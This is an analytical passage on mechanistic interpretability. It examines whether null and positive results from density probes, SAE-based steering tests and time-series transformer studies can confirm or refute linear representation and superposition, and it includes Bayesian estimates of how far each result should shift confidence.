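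In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version of linear representation, in which networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of them this way. He considers the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the rest. For example, a chess program might follow the rule for moving a knight without any part of its activations representing that rule.

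A null result would not count against the weak version. If anything, a French readout that stays equally accurate at every density would be another example that supports it.

The strong version predicts a slope for most features if the network also stores far more features than it has dimensions and a linear readout can recover each of them. It does not predict one by itself, since a network with fewer features than dimensions could make all its feature directions perpendicular. Welch's minimum average overlap also applies to fitted readouts, provided each returns 1 for its own feature. With m features and d dimensions, the table of overlaps still has ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most d, so its squared entries must add up to at least m²/d.

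Only a few features can therefore avoid interference. With 131,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than 4,096, or about 3%, can have readouts with no overlap. If all features are independent, equally frequent and equally strong, at most 13% can have a slope below a tenth of 1/d. The chance that five randomly drawn features all belong to this group is less than 1 in 20,000, so five tight null results would be strong evidence against the combination.

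Nobody knows how to draw features at random from a language model. Researchers probe for properties they can name, such as French, and these may well be unusually frequent and important. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often kept such features separate from the others. Twenty flat slopes for named concepts would therefore show that interference rarely disturbs the probes people build, but they would not rule out extensive overlap among unnamed features.

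A single null result can contradict the narrower claim that the French direction lies at random among the others, provided that the flat slope is precisely estimated, k varied over features in general, and their contributions did not cancel. Large residual noise would be more troubling than a flat slope for the strong claim that nearly everything the network uses is a direction. If that claim is right, adding features to the researcher's list should explain more and more of the noise. If adding features stops helping, the network may be using another kind of structure, although the list might also just lack the right features.

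### Null results from steering and forecasting

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla explicitly treats linear representation as a hypothesis that a steering experiment could refute. Shukla reasons that if a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing the vector with an SAE should recover the SAE's entry for that concept more often than chance. The paper is listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but the listing does not specify whether it is for the main conference or a workshop.

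The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of computing steering vectors and five layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right entry was among the top twenty for at most 0.4% of concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors computed by gradient training changed the model's behaviour most, but they were nearly perpendicular to the entries for their concepts.

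Low power probably does not explain this result. If the SAE has 16,384 entries, like the public one for Gemma-2-2B mentioned earlier, twenty random entries would include the right one for about one concept in 950. If each combination was tested on all 950 concepts, a rate of 0.4% is about four correct concepts, and six would have been significant after correction.

But the failed prediction again assumed that the concept has a direction, that the steering method finds it, that the SAE has learned an entry for it, and that the researcher has matched the entry to the right concept. It also assumed that the SAE decomposes steering vectors correctly, although SAEs normally learn from whole activations rather than differences between them. *AxBench* (Wu et al.), the benchmark that supplied some of Shukla's concepts, found that SAEs were not competitive with other methods at either detecting concepts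 or steering. The SAE entries may therefore be a poor standard for judging the steering vectors.

The steering vectors are also suspect, because a vector can steer well without lying along the concept's direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors can have practically the same effect on behaviour, and reports that perpendicular changes to a vector leave it nearly as effective. Shukla's low recovery rates are good evidence that successful steering doesn't prove what a vector represents, which is also the paper's main conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence against linear representation.

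Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in single-layer transformers that forecast time series such as electricity use, road traffic and the weather. The models had 16 to 128 dimensions, and their forecasts were broadly comparable to those of the published three-layer version, PatchTST. Yıldırım trained SAEs on the neurons inside the layer, with dictionaries half to four times the size of the neuron layer, and then made forecasts from the reconstructed activations.

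If the neurons held many superposed features, the larger dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better. On average, the two dictionary sizes differed by only 0.214% in their effect on forecast error. On road traffic, more than half of the larger dictionary's entries never became active at three of the four forecast lengths, but nearly all became active on the other benchmarks. Making one of the ten most active entries five times as strong changed the forecasts by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

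Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks do not require superposition, but does not claim that such networks never use it. This is plausible, because simple linear models do about as well on the same data, so the task may involve fewer features than the layer has dimensions. Features would then not need to overlap, and could still be represented linearly.

The dictionary comparison, however, is less sensitive than it looks. For one road-traffic forecast, the smaller dictionary averaged only 0.3 active entries per input segment. At least 70% of the segments therefore had no active entries and received exactly the same reconstruction, yet the forecast error rose by only 3%. If the forecast hardly depends on how these activations vary, its accuracy is a poor guide to how many features they contain. The study also did not vary density or measure the error of a fixed readout,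 so its null result concerns the need for superposition rather than noise.

### Are linear claims too flexible to refute?

A sceptic can point out that "feature" has no fixed definition. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* lists several, including any noticeable property of the input whose representation can be edited to change the model's behaviour sensibly. Smith asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" are separate features, and imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, one for each colour and shape. A large SAE might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. A red circle has two active features under the first description and one under the second, so a researcher who dislikes a slope could switch to the other count.

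Overlaps chosen after the fact can fit even more results. With 500 test texts and at least 500 features whose values differ enough between texts, some set of overlaps reproduces every error exactly, whatever caused the errors. Results from SAEs are also ambiguous evidence for superposition. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the superposition hypothesis, notes that SAEs may succeed for other reasons, and that an SAE may find more features than there are neurons because the network encodes information redundantly or the dictionary is too large. It rates superposition as validated in toy models but at best "causally suggestive" in real ones.

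The theory is arguably testable, because it has definite consequences once the researcher fixes the features and overlaps in advance. The minimum average overlap, the worst-case bounds and the slope for random directions all have explicit formulas, and overlaps measured on calibration texts predict the sign and size of each error on new texts. These predictions could easily be wrong. *Case Study* also considers the hypothesis falsifiable, because the interference measured in toy models could be compared with the geometry, and the two agreed.

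Superposition is testable, although the sceptic is right about how people often use it as an explanation. An explanation based on specific measured overlaps between features can be shown to be wrong, and it doesn't require a complete list of the model's features.

### What a positive slope would show

A slope would be as easy to misread as a null result, because several rivals to superposition also predict noisier readings on dense texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this kind of problem contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence that supports one theory supports a rival equally well, and distinguishes it from Duhem's problem.

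Scatter could also grow because the network encodes French nonlinearly. If the network makes the French component stronger or weaker depending on what else is in the text, readings on French texts would scatter more as the context became richer, even without any overlap. English texts have no French component to rescale, so their scatter should not grow. Random overlap affects both, so growth only on French texts would be evidence against overlap as the cause.

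Alternatively, the network may add a separate component for each combination of features, such as "handwritten and Norwegian". Sixty-four features form 2,016 pairs. If every pair adds a random direction of strength 0.2, the pairs contribute a variance of 2,016 × 0.04/d = 81/d, more than the 64/d from the single features. The total variance would rise faster than k, and shifts measured for one attribute at a time would not predict the excess. A defender of the linear account could call every pair a feature. By Lakatos's standard, this is progress only if shifts measured for the pairs predict the errors on new texts.

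Competition in attention can also increase the scatter if the model copies the relevant information to the target token in some dense texts but not in others. Steering has a similar problem, because side effects do not prove that features overlap. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports that steering one feature often affected many concepts even though the features hardly interacted, and warns that features in separate spaces do not guarantee selective steering.

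Unlike these other explanations, interference predicts that the error on each text will agree with independently measured overlaps. The agreement may be partial. If the variance rises by 0.0010 for each added attribute but the measured shifts account for only 0.0003 of that, interference from those attributes explains 30% of the growth.

The slope can also match the prediction while most of the probe's noise comes from something other than interference. With the predicted slope of 0.00024 and residual noise of 0.25, interference accounts for only 28% of the variance at k = 100.

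Even complete agreement would show only interference, not superposition, because the overlaps may come from the probe's training texts, as in the newspaper example. Shi and colleagues count a case as superposition only if the feature directions themselves overlap and a single decoder can still recover all the features. If no linear readout can remove the interference, French may have a direction but still be linearly inaccessible on dense texts. Garg and colleagues quantify this gap between having a direction and being linearly accessible.

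### How far a result should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change a researcher's confidence that interference is the main source of this probe's noise. Suppose the researcher starts at even odds and thinks that a slope would appear with probability 0.8 if interference is the main source and 0.3 if it is not. The 0.3 allows for the rival explanations. A null then has probability 0.2 under interference and 0.7 otherwise, so it lowers the probability of interference to

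0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22.

A slope raises the probability of superposition to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. The table compares this test with a weaker one and with one that counts as positive only if the errors also match the measured overlaps. All the input probabilities are illustrative.

| Test | Positive result if interference is the main source | Positive result otherwise | Probability of interference after a null | Probability after a positive result |
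|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good density test | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Weak density test | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Errors must match measured overlaps | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The weak test hardly changes the odds in either direction. A test can be this weak without any single serious flaw. Even if interference is the main source of noise, the test can detect this only if the density varies, the contributions don't cancel and the sample is large enough. If these conditions are independent and each holds with probability 0.93, all three hold with probability about 0.8, but if each holds with probability 0.74, that falls to about 0.4.

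Requiring a match with the measured overlaps mainly makes a positive result more convincing, because the rival explanations rarely produce one. It makes a null result little more informative, because errors in the measured overlaps could also cause the match to fail.

The same null result is only weak evidence against linear representation. If a flat slope has probability 0.45 when features are linear and 0.5 when they are not, observing one lowers the probability of linear representation from 0.5 to 0.47.

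A second null result from an equally good test would lower the probability of interference from 0.22 to about 0.08, but only if the two tests could fail for different reasons. Running the same probe on more texts of the same kind would not help if information about the added attributes never reaches the target token. The second result would be much more informative if the test used new attributes, placed closer to the token and checked with their own probes.
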